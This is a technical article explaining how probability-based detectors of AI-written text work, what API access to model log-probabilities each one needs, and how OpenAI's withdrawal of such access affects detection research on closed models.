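# Detecting AI-Written Text with Closed Models: The Access Detectors Need and What Is Lost Without It

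## How detectors use a language model's probabilities

A detector of AI-written text is a program that estimates, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into trained classifiers, watermarks and zero-shot detectors. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and machine text, and often does badly on subjects, languages or models missing from its training set. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that the model's owner has to add while the model generates the text. A zero-shot detector needs neither labelled examples nor the owner's help. It runs the finished passage through a language model and measures the probability the model assigns to each word, given the words before it.

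This last approach is difficult with closed commercial models because their owners reveal few or none of the probabilities. How much this limits a detector depends on how it uses the probabilities.

### From logits to log-probabilities

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. A function called the softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

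$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(u_v/t)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/t)}$$

Here $v$ is one token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $t$ is the temperature. At $t=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. A lower temperature moves probability towards tokens that were already likely. The full distribution is the complete list of probabilities at one position, which add up to 1.

*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives example probabilities for the token after "President" in the sentence "President Joe Biden spoke." They are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". The other 0.28 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, called the tail. Detectors work with logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The log-probability of "Joe" is about −0.99 and that of "Donald" is about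 −2.21. Values closer to zero mean more probable tokens.

A detector runs the finished passage through a language model and records the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. The model usually doesn't need to generate any text. The model that supplies these probabilities is the scoring model, and the model that wrote the passage, if a model wrote it, is the source model. They may be the same model, but the detector's user often does not know what the source model was.

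### Why machine text leans towards probable tokens

Most systems deliberately avoid words the model considers unlikely, because these tend to derail the text. Such words therefore appear less often than the model's own probabilities imply. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, built a detection tool that uses this pattern. They compared three sources of generated articles, two of them samples from the early language model GPT-2, with three sources of human writing. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the generated texts did.

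The effect depends heavily on the sampling method. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages with each of several sampling methods. They then computed the passages' perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability. A perplexity of 12 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

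| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 1.50 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| Human writing | 12.38 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 |

Text sampled from the full distribution was less probable than human text, so a detector that flagged probable passages would have been more likely to flag the human text. Such a detector responds to a concentration of likely tokens, which machine-written text can lack. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid the most probable wording because they try not to state the obvious.

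In chat models, alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant, concentrates the probabilities further. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and found that tuning cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few candidates left, the sampling method matters much less. They also found that a base model's distribution narrows in a similar way after a short opening in an assistant's style, and they hypothesise that tuning mostly steers text towards continuations for which the base model's distribution was already narrow. If so, that would help explain why a detector can use one model's probabilities to identify text written by another.

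Detection results from the same period fit this account. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) detected text from ChatGPT more accurately than text from the older GPT-3, and suggested instruction tuning and human feedback as the reason. This explanation was speculative, and GPT-4, which also had such training, was harder to detect than ChatGPT.

### Scores from one pass through the model

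Every score below reduces a passage of $n$ tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, to one number. The scoring model gives each token $x_j$ a probability $p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$ given the tokens before it. Researchers usually report a score's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that a random AI-written text scores higher than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The simplest score is the average log-probability:

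$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

A high average log-probability per token suggests that a machine wrote the passage. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI instead set a threshold on the passage's total probability, without dividing by length. Using GPT-2's probabilities, this method detected text generated by top-k sampling with 83–85% accuracy. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs did better. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) credits the total log-probability score to that report, and the per-token tests of probability, rank and entropy to GLTR.

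Rank discards the probability and keeps only a token's place when the scoring model sorts its vocabulary from most to least likely. "Joe" has rank 1 and "Donald" has rank 3. A passage's score is its average rank, and a low average suggests that a machine wrote it. A single rare word can have a rank in the tens of thousands and dominate the average, so later detectors average the logarithm of the rank instead. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested five open models on news articles, with each model scoring its own output, and found an average AUROC of 0.76 for rank, 0.83 for average log-probability and 0.87 for log-rank.

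Entropy measures how open the choice was at each position, whichever token came next:

$$H_j=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j})$$

The entropy score is the average of $H_j$ over the passage. Gehrmann and colleagues, who trace the use of entropy in detection to a 2008 paper by Thomas Lavergne and colleagues, expected generated text to have low entropy. Entropy is a poor score alone, and machine text does not consistently score higher or lower than human text. Mitchell and colleagues found that high entropy more often indicated machine text. When they treated it as the sign of machine text, their average AUROC was 0.57 for news and 0.38 for stories. Bao and colleagues did the same for ChatGPT's writing, with the small open model GPT-Neo as scorer, and the average was 0.27. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the signal is real but reversed, so ChatGPT's text tended to have lower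 entropy than human text, as we would expect from the narrowing effect of alignment tuning.

### DetectGPT: comparison with altered copies

All these scores can mislead because some subjects are more predictable than others. A human-written recipe can be more probable than a machine-written fantasy story. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues released in January 2023, addresses this by comparing each passage with slightly altered versions of itself.

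The procedure masks random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the words. A second model, T5, fills the gaps with plausible substitutes. After about 100 such copies, the detector computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy under the scoring model, and takes the difference:

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\log p(\tilde x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an altered copy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over copies. Dividing by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities improves detection slightly. The hypothesis is that small edits nearly always make a model's own text less probable, whereas edits to human text can raise or lower its probability.

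The name "curvature" comes from calculus. For a function $f$ of one variable and a small step $h$,

$$f(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x+h)+f(x-h)\big]\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}h^2f''(x)$$

The left side is positive at the top of a hill, where the second derivative $f''$ is negative. Averaging over random directions extends the result to many dimensions, with the sum of the second derivatives in place of $f''$. DetectGPT's difference is therefore a rough measure of how sharply log-probability falls away around the passage. (Terminology is inconsistent here. Mitchell and colleagues follow the mathematical convention and say that machine text lies in regions of negative curvature. The Fast-DetectGPT paper calls the same hilltop shape positive curvature.)

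On news articles generated by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. But it needed about a hundred evaluations for each passage.

### Fast-DetectGPT: comparison with the expected value

Fast-DetectGPT, from October 2023, removes the altered copies. Bao and colleagues keep the passage fixed and ask, at each position, how the actual token compares with the alternatives that the model could have chosen there. The score, called curvature from here on, is

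$$\text{curvature}(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the log-probability one would expect if the scoring model had picked every token itself, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation around that value. Both are sums over positions:

$$\mu=\sum_j\mu_j,\qquad \mu_j=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j})$$

$$\sigma^2=\sum_j\Big(\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<j})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<j})-\mu_j^2\Big)$$

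For the word after "President", suppose the tail's 0.28 is split among 28 tokens at 0.01 each. The expected log-probability $\mu_j$ is then −2.24, and the standard deviation is 1.52. "Joe", at −0.99, is 0.82 standard deviations above the expected value, "Donald" is almost exactly at it, and each of the 28 rare tokens is 1.56 below. Over a whole passage, the differences from the expected values add up, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the length. If tokens exceed their expected log-probability by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, the curvature over 100 tokens is therefore 3. Bao and colleagues report values around 3 for machine-written news and around 0 for human-written news, and their accuracy rose steadily with passage length.

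Text sampled from the scoring model's full distribution has an expected curvature of zero, because $\mu$ is by definition the average for such text. A high curvature means that the writer favoured likely tokens more than sampling from that distribution would. Top-k sampling, a low temperature or a source model with a narrower distribution can all produce this.

The numerator, $\log p(x)-\mu$, is the sum of two older scores, log-probability and entropy, because $-\mu$ is the total entropy. On text from five open models, each scoring its own output, average log-probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.87, while entropy alone reached 0.50, no better than guessing. Curvature reached 0.99, because adding entropy corrects the log-probability for how predictable the passage was likely to be. Fast-DetectGPT also took under four minutes to finish a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

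The general form of the method uses two models. A sampling model $q$ generates the alternatives and the scoring model $p$ evaluates them, so $\mu_j$ becomes $\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j})$, and $\sigma$ changes accordingly. For text from unknown sources, Bao and colleagues used GPT-J as the sampling model and GPT-Neo as the scoring model.

### Binoculars: a ratio of two perplexities

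Binoculars makes a similar correction by division. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) motivate it in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* with what they call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair, so a threshold on perplexity would attribute the passage to a human.

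Their remedy divides the passage's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another model on the same text:

$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j})}$$

In the standard version, $p$ is the performer, Falcon-7B-Instruct, and $q$ is the observer, Falcon-7B, which is the untuned version of the same model. The two models must share a tokenizer so that their vocabularies match. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, although its raw perplexity was above the average for human text.

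The Binoculars paper describes the numerator as computed with the observer, but its experiments use the performer. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of detectors on disaster-related social media posts, describes the code as matching the formula here. In this form, the denominator is Fast-DetectGPT's two-model $\mu$ with the sign changed and divided by length. The two detectors therefore start from almost the same quantities, but Binoculars takes their ratio, while Fast-DetectGPT takes their difference and divides it by $\sigma$.

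Neither correction distinguishes machine text from text that a model has memorised. The US Constitution has a log-perplexity of 0.668 and a log cross-perplexity of 0.879, a ratio of 0.76, which is well within the range classed as machine text. Three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell below the threshold.

Both methods are still standard baselines. *SPADE*, a November 2026 paper on a newer detector, runs each with the original Falcon pair and with pairs from the Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families. It also tests NTS, a 2026 score that compares a passage's values at a high and a low temperature.

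### Two meanings of "black-box"

Papers on detection often describe methods as white-box or black-box, but they disagree about which model the terms refer to. The survey by Yang and colleagues classifies methods by access to the source model, which is the model that wrote the text. Detection is white-box if the detector can see at least some of that model's logits, and black-box otherwise. The Fast-DetectGPT paper makes much the same distinction. A year later, in *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues instead classified methods by access to the scoring model. A method is white-box in this sense if it has full access to its scoring model, and black-box if it can reach that model only through a company's programming interface. Bao and colleagues note that this differs from the survey's definition.

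The two conventions can give the same experiment opposite labels. Suppose Fast-DetectGPT examines an essay by GPT-4, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model. This is black-box detection if the label refers to the source model, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's internals, but white-box detection if it refers to the scoring model, since anyone can download GPT-Neo. The labels are reversed when DetectGPT examines text from GPT-3 and gets its log-probabilities from GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface.

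The scoring-model convention is more useful for studying closed models, because a detector's calculations depend on the model that supplies the numbers. From here on, "white-box detector" means one that needs the full distribution, or other internals, of its scoring model, whether or not that model also wrote the passage. An open-weight model that stands in for a source model that is closed is called a surrogate, and a mismatch between the two usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

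### What the accuracy figures measure

A detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of AI-written texts it catches, and a false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, so researchers can use it to compare scores without choosing a threshold.

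Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds that no one would use because they produce too many false positives. If a school checks 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a 10% false positive rate means 1,000 innocent students are accused, and even a 1% rate means 100 are. A more practical measure is the true positive rate at a fixed, tolerable false positive rate.

A detector can do very well on the first measure and fail completely on the second. Suppose 2% of human texts, perhaps legal boilerplate, score higher than every AI-written text, and all other human texts score lower than every AI-written text. A random AI-written text then outscores a random human one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts must be higher than every AI-written text's score, so it catches none of them.

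In practice, detection results with the same AUROC can differ widely at low false positive rates. Hans and colleagues tested several pairs of scoring models on several datasets, and in two cases the AUROC was 0.9968. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 60% of machine texts in one case and 32% in the other. At 0.01%, the figures were 21% and 0.3%. A more recent benchmark, *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), also found detectors with similar AUROCs, one of which did clearly better at low false positive rates. *ARB* (2026) uses the true positive rate at 1% false positives as its main metric and AUROC as its second, because detectors can keep a respectable AUROC while catching almost nothing at that level.

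Fast-DetectGPT's results on short stories illustrate how AUROC usually relates to the share of AI-written text caught at a fixed false positive rate. On ChatGPT's stories, its AUROC was 0.99, and it caught 87% of them at a 1% false positive rate and 98% at 10%. On GPT-4's stories, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.96, but it caught 89% only at a 10% false positive rate, about the same share as it caught of ChatGPT's stories at 1%.

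Measuring detection at a low false positive rate requires many human texts, and tests often have few. The story test used 150 human passages, so the one or two highest-scoring passages determined the 1% threshold. The Binoculars paper reports detecting over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but its news set had 2,500 human articles. One false positive in 2,500 is a rate of 0.04%, so on that set the reported figure amounts to the share of machine texts detected with no false positives, and it cannot establish a false positive rate as low as 0.01%.

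## What each detector needs to see

The company behind a closed model chooses what its API returns, and different detection scores need different outputs. Yang and colleagues distinguish four situations, in which the person running the detector has the source model's full weights, only part of its output probabilities, only its name, or no idea which model it was. They expect detection to become harder in that order. But this ordering mixes how much a model's owner reveals with whether anyone knows which model wrote the text, so the six levels below consider only access to the scoring model.

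### Six levels of access

From most to least, a user may have:

1. Weights and hidden states: the user can run the model and read the vectors it computes internally.
2. Full distribution: the user supplies a passage and gets the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. Input log-probabilities with top-K: the user gets the log-probability of each token in the supplied passage, plus the K most likely tokens at each position and their probabilities.
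4. Input log-probabilities alone: the user gets the log-probability of each token in the supplied passage, with no alternatives.
5. Output log-probabilities with top-K: the user gets log-probabilities and alternatives only for text that the model generates in reply.
6. Generated text only: the user gets the reply and no probabilities.

The table gives the least access at which a user can compute each score exactly.

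| Score | Least access | What the calculation uses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (PHD) | Weights and hidden states | A vector for every token |
| Binoculars, two-model curvature | Full distribution, from two models | Every token's probability under both models |
| One-model curvature | Full distribution | The passage's log-probabilities and all the probabilities at each position |
| Entropy | Full distribution | All the probabilities at each position |
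| Rank, log-rank | Full distribution | Each token's place in the sorted vocabulary |
| LRR | Full distribution | Each token's log-probability and rank |
| NPR | Full distribution | Token ranks in the passage and in altered copies |
| Share of tokens outside the top K | Input log-probabilities with top-K | Whether each token is on the list |
| Average log-probability, perplexity | Input log-probabilities alone | Each token's log-probability |
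| DetectGPT | Input log-probabilities alone | Log-probabilities of the passage and about 100 altered copies |
| DNA-GPT, Revise-Detect | Generated text only | The model's continuations or revisions of the passage |

The LRR and NPR scores come from *DetectLLM* (2023). LRR divides a passage's log-probability by its log-rank, and NPR compares the passage's log-rank with that of altered copies. DNA-GPT has a model continue a truncated passage and compares the continuations with the original ending. Revise-Detect, as *DetectRL* (2024) describes it, is based on the idea that ChatGPT makes fewer edits to machine text than to human text.

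Scores that use rank need the full distribution because a top-K list gives no rank for a token that isn't on it. Input log-probabilities with top-K are the minimum access for only one score in the table, a simple count. They are mainly useful for estimating the rest of the distribution.

More access does not guarantee better detection. Entropy needs the full distribution, but it did no better than guessing when Bao and colleagues had five open models score their own text. In the same tests, DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with input log-probabilities alone, ahead of log-rank at 0.90 and LRR at 0.93. DetectGPT makes up for its limited access with extra computation, scoring altered copies of the text instead of using the probabilities of alternative tokens.

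PHD is the only score in the table that needs a model's hidden states. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) pass about 300 tokens through RoBERTa-base, an open model that encodes text but does not generate it. The model produces an embedding for each token, a vector that represents the token in its context, and these vectors form a cloud of points. The cloud's intrinsic dimension $d$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the cloud.

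To estimate $d$, they draw random subsets of $n$ points and join each subset with the shortest possible network of lines. The network's total length $E$ grows with $n$ according to

$$\log E\approx\Big(1-\frac{1}{d}\Big)\log n+\text{constant}$$

so the slope of a fitted line gives $d$. Human text in several alphabetic languages has a dimension of about 9, and AI text is about 1.5 lower. These correspond to slopes of 0.889 and 0.867, a small difference to measure with 300 points. Human-written Wikipedia articles also vary among themselves, with a standard deviation of about 1.0.

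PHD needs the most access, but it can still be used on text from closed models because it scores the text with an open model. The access requirement would be a problem only if someone wanted to use a closed model's own embeddings.

### Input and output log-probabilities

No score in the table has output log-probabilities as its minimum. They describe the wrong text.

When a language model processes a passage, it computes a probability distribution for the next word at every position. It needs only the final distribution to begin a reply, but a detector needs all the earlier ones, which show how probable the words in the passage were. The model computes these anyway, so an interface can return them with little extra computation.

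OpenAI's older completions interface can return log-probabilities for text the user supplies. Its reference page, *Create completion*, describes a setting called echo that returns the prompt along with the completion, and another that adds log-probabilities with up to five alternatives per position. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues used echo to score passages without generating new text, and got the log-probability of every token in the passage, including those not among the five most likely.

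Chat interfaces that return log-probabilities may return them only for the reply. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide to the feature in its chat interface, covers only output tokens. Its suggested uses include checking how confident the model was in a classification and whether it had enough information to answer a question. Bao and colleagues similarly suggest that the top-K probabilities from chat interfaces might help indicate how much of a reply the model has made up.

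Suppose a teacher pastes a student's essay into a chat interface and gets a 200-token reply, with probabilities for the twenty most likely tokens at each position. None of these 4,000 probabilities measures how probable the student's words were. Asking the model to repeat the essay word for word does not help, because with the essay in the prompt, nearly every token would be close to certain, whoever wrote the essay.

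### One query per position

As a workaround, the user can send the first part of the essay, ask for one more token, and look for the essay's real next token in the top-K list. Repeating this at every position should produce the missing input log-probabilities.

For a 500-token passage, this takes 500 calls. The prompts contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 499 tokens of the passage, for a total of

$$\frac{500\times499}{2}=124{,}750$$

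input tokens. With echo, the same job takes one call and 500 input tokens. A 30-token instruction in every call would add another 15,000. The total grows with the square of the length, so a 1,000-token passage needs about half a million tokens. Caching, in which a provider reuses its work on text it has recently processed, could cut the cost considerably because each prompt repeats nearly all of the one before. It would not reduce the number of calls.

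A single essay would need 500 calls, which is affordable, but a school with 10,000 essays of the same length would need five million. DetectGPT would need 50,500 calls for one essay because it scores 100 altered copies as well as the original.

A more serious problem is that the workaround often gives only an upper bound on a token's probability. If the passage's next token is not in the top-K list, the user knows only that it is no more probable than the last token listed, and no more probable than all the unlisted tokens combined. In the earlier example, the three most likely tokens after "President" had probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. If the passage continues with any other token, that token's probability is at most 0.11 and its log-probability at most −2.21. The true probability could be one in a hundred (a log-probability of −4.6) or one in a million (−13.8). A few such tokens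 can leave the passage's total log-probability largely unknown.

Using the upper bound in place of the true value would also bias the detector. It makes a passage look more probable than it is, especially if the passage has many unlikely words. Human writers use more of these words, as GLTR's comparison with GPT-2 showed, so the bias makes human text look more like machine text. A longer list reduces the bias but does not remove it.

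The other failure is that a chat model may respond to the prefix instead of continuing it. An example in OpenAI's guide prompts GPT-4o mini, now an old model, to autocomplete the sentence "My least favorite TV show is Breaking Bad", and lists the three most likely next tokens after each prefix. The model often starts the sentence again from "My".

| Text so far | Real next word | Its probability | Probability of "My" |
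|---|---|---|---|
| My | least | not listed, at most 1.7% | 92% |
| My least | favorite | 12% | 88% |
| My least favorite | TV | not listed, at most 0.6% | 95% |
| My least favorite TV | show | 56% | 44% |
| My least favorite TV show | is | 49% | 49% |
| My least favorite TV show is | Breaking | not listed, at most 5.1% | 62% |

Three of the six real next words are missing from the lists. For the other three, the figures mostly reflect how likely the model was to start again. After "My least", for example, "favorite" has a probability of 12%, but it has 99.8% of the probability that remains when "My" is excluded. Its log-probability is −2.13 with "My" included and almost zero without it.

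Excluding the restart works here because the restart always begins with the same recognisable word. But a chat model could also respond to half an essay with a comment, a question or an offer of help, and a user could not list every way these could begin. Newer models may follow the autocomplete instruction more reliably, but a detector would need them to follow it at nearly every position.

A milder form of the problem remains even when an interface returns input log-probabilities. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the scoring model to detect its own writing and tried several introductions before the passage. The AUROC rose from 0.73 with no introduction to 0.97 with one that gave the model the role of an author and presented the passage as an article by a writer. GPT-3.5 improved less, from 0.91 to 0.96, and the introduction had less effect on two base models, which are not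 trained as assistants. A chat model's probabilities depend on the kind of exchange the text appears to belong to, so a detector has to provide a suitable context as well as the passage.

### Three sums instead of the full distribution

Curvature needs the full distribution at every position, which sounds like a lot for a company to disclose. But the calculation can take place on the company's side, and the formula shows how little has to come back. With $L$ for the passage's log-probability, curvature is $(L-\mu)/\sigma$, and $L$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are all sums over positions:

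$$L=\sum_j\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}),\qquad \mu=\sum_j\mu_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2$$

The variances $\sigma_j^2$ add up because Fast-DetectGPT keeps the passage fixed and treats the alternatives at each position as independent of those elsewhere. A provider could therefore process the passage once and return only three running totals. These give exactly the same curvature as the full distributions, which contain 25 million probabilities for a passage of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

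Suppose a provider returns $L=-210$, $\mu=-250$ and $\sigma^2=180$ for a 100-token passage. The standard deviation is 13.4, so the curvature is $(L-\mu)/\sigma = 40/13.4$, or about 3.0, a typical value for machine text in Bao and colleagues' tests. The same totals give an average log-probability of −2.1 and an average entropy of 2.5. If the provider also returned a total for log-rank, a detector could compute LRR as well.

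This is derived from the formula and does not describe an existing service. In the Fast-DetectGPT paper, Bao and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that companies' interfaces could return curvature without significant extra computation. Returning three totals would be more useful than returning the finished score because users could also compute the simpler scores and combine results from several parts of a document.

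### What the sums could reveal

A user could still reconstruct the full distribution at a position from the totals by submitting a passage once for each token in the vocabulary, changing only the last token. $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ would stay the same, because at each position they depend only on the tokens before it. Any difference in $L$ between two submissions would therefore be the difference between the log-probabilities of their final tokens.

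With a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take 50,000 queries per position, so usage limits would make it impractical at scale. Input log-probabilities alone allow the same reconstruction, so this risk is not specific to the three sums. A cautious provider could return only the curvature, rounded to one decimal place. With the standard deviation of 13.4 from the example, each step of 0.1 in the score corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 in log-probability, or nearly a factor of four in probability. Rounding would therefore blur the differences between individual tokens, but the score would still be precise enough for detection, since the scores of human and machine news articles typically differ by about 3.

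The totals could also help someone test whether a passage was in the model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) does this with a score called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the log-probabilities of a passage's least likely tokens. Using the lowest 20% of tokens worked best. Min-K% Prob had an average AUROC of 0.72, about 7% higher than that of perplexity, which a user could calculate from $L$ and the passage's length.

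A later version, Min-K%++, is closer to curvature. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives its score for each token as

$$\frac{\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

which is the curvature of a one-token passage. This overlap helps to explain why curvature can't distinguish machine text from text that a model has memorised. Min-K%++ needs a value for each token, and passage totals don't provide this directly. A user could recover the values by submitting longer and longer prefixes and subtracting each set of totals from the next.

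How much this would reveal depends on the text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports results for Min-K%++ on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. On the largest model, the method scored 0.60 for Wikipedia, 0.55 for biomedical papers, 0.54 for general web pages and 0.82 for GitHub code, where guessing would score 0.5. A company that returned the three sums would therefore give outsiders a weak test for most prose and a fairly good one for code. However, scores rose with model size for all four kinds of text, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger than 12 billion parameters, so the test could work better on them.

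### Binoculars and the need for token names

In one-model curvature, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ at each position depend on the list of probabilities but not on which token has which. Bao and colleagues point out in *Glimpse* that the same is true of entropy, rank and log-rank. Their method relies on this, because it estimates the missing probabilities without working out which tokens they belong to.

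Binoculars does need the token names. Its denominator multiplies each token's probability under one model by the same token's log-probability under the other, so the calculation has to match tokens between the two models. For example, both models might assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a vocabulary of three tokens. The contribution to the denominator is 0.80 if they rank the tokens in the same order and 1.43 if the top two are swapped in one model, even though the sorted lists of probabilities are identical in both cases.

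This can change how a passage is classified. If every position looked like the example and the passage's log-perplexity were 1.0, its Binoculars score would be 1.25 with agreement and 0.70 with disagreement. The standard threshold is 0.901, so the passage would be labeled human-written at 1.25 and machine-written at 0.70.

If the two lists don't name their tokens, a user could assume that both models rank the tokens in the same order. This assumption gives the smallest possible denominator and so the highest possible score. At a fixed threshold, the resulting errors would make the detector miss some machine text but not flag any additional human text.

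In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues say that their method can extend every white-box detector they list except PHD to closed models. The list includes Binoculars, but they did not test their method on it. Their statement is correct for a version of Binoculars that uses the same model twice, because the denominator is then just the model's entropy. The score becomes $L/\mu$, which a user could calculate from two of the three sums. Hans and colleagues tried this version with Falcon-7B and found it competitive, but the standard pair did better on news, stories and essays. When they trained one copy of Falcon-7B to follow instructions and left the other unchanged, detection improved almost steadily with more training. The one-model version therefore loses the accuracy that comes from the difference between the two models.

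For the standard two-model version, *Glimpse* would need an extra step to align the two models' probabilities token by token. Interfaces usually name the top-K tokens, so a user could match any that appear on both models' lists. For all other tokens, the user would have to guess which probabilities correspond. The guess might be good enough when nearly all the probability is in the top few tokens, but this has not been tested. The two models must also share a tokenizer, which rules out many pairs from different companies.

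Two-model curvature has the same difficulty, since its $\mu$ also combines the probabilities of two models. Giving up the second model may reduce detection performance only slightly. When Bao and colleagues had three open models each score their own text, using GPT-J to supply the alternatives raised the average AUROC only from 0.9925 to 0.9945.

A company could avoid the matching problem by running both models itself, for example a chat model and its base model. It could then compute the Binoculars denominator internally and return two totals, without token names. A user who wanted to pair a closed model with an open one would still need the closed model's probabilities labeled by token, or would have to send the open model's probabilities to the company so it could do the calculation.

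## What commercial models reveal

OpenAI appears to no longer offer a commercial model that returns input log-probabilities, which a detector needs to score a finished passage. Its older completions interface could return them, but the last models that worked with it were due to shut down in September and October 2026. Some current models still return output log-probabilities if the user turns reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September, returns none.

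OpenAI's decisions have affected detection research more than other companies' decisions have, because DetectGPT and Glimpse both got their scores for closed models from OpenAI's API.

### The completions interface and its end

In July 2023, OpenAI labelled the completions interface, which had the echo option, "legacy" and said it planned no new models for it. It retired the older completions models on 4 January 2024. Two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, replaced the original GPT-3 models, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct replaced the models trained to follow instructions.

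Later in 2023, OpenAI stopped users of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from combining echo with log-probabilities. They could still get log-probabilities for text the model generated, but not for text they supplied. The two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, still allowed the combination. Some completions versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also allowed it for a time, so Bao and colleagues could use GPT-4 as a scoring model in *Glimpse*. When that access ended, the public demonstration of Glimpse could use only the two base models.

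These two models were then scheduled for retirement as well. Microsoft, which sells separate access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, set the date at 27 January 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedule gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date on its own service for both models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The remaining completions versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were to follow on 23 October, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of the two base models.

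The shutdowns almost certainly went ahead. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed all these models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, where a postponed one would presumably have stayed. The volunteer-run site endoflife.date, which tracks software retirements, lists them as ended on the planned dates, although its volunteers may just have copied the schedule. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), an article in a Brazilian technology magazine, also reported on 27 October that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 on 23 October.

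On 8 November, OpenAI's reference page still described the echo option, but the only models it named were the three due to shut down in September. OpenAI notes that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a retired model. Without that capacity, researchers can no longer repeat the Glimpse experiments that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as scoring models.

### Chat models and reasoning models

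OpenAI's chat interface has never fully replaced the older completions interface, because it returns log-probabilities only for the reply, not for text the user supplies. In December 2023, it offered up to five alternative tokens at each position, and the limit later rose to 20.

Reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, brought a further restriction. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since the first, o1-preview. Another user had used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust a model's answers, but had to stop after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The interface rejects requests for log-probabilities from these models with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

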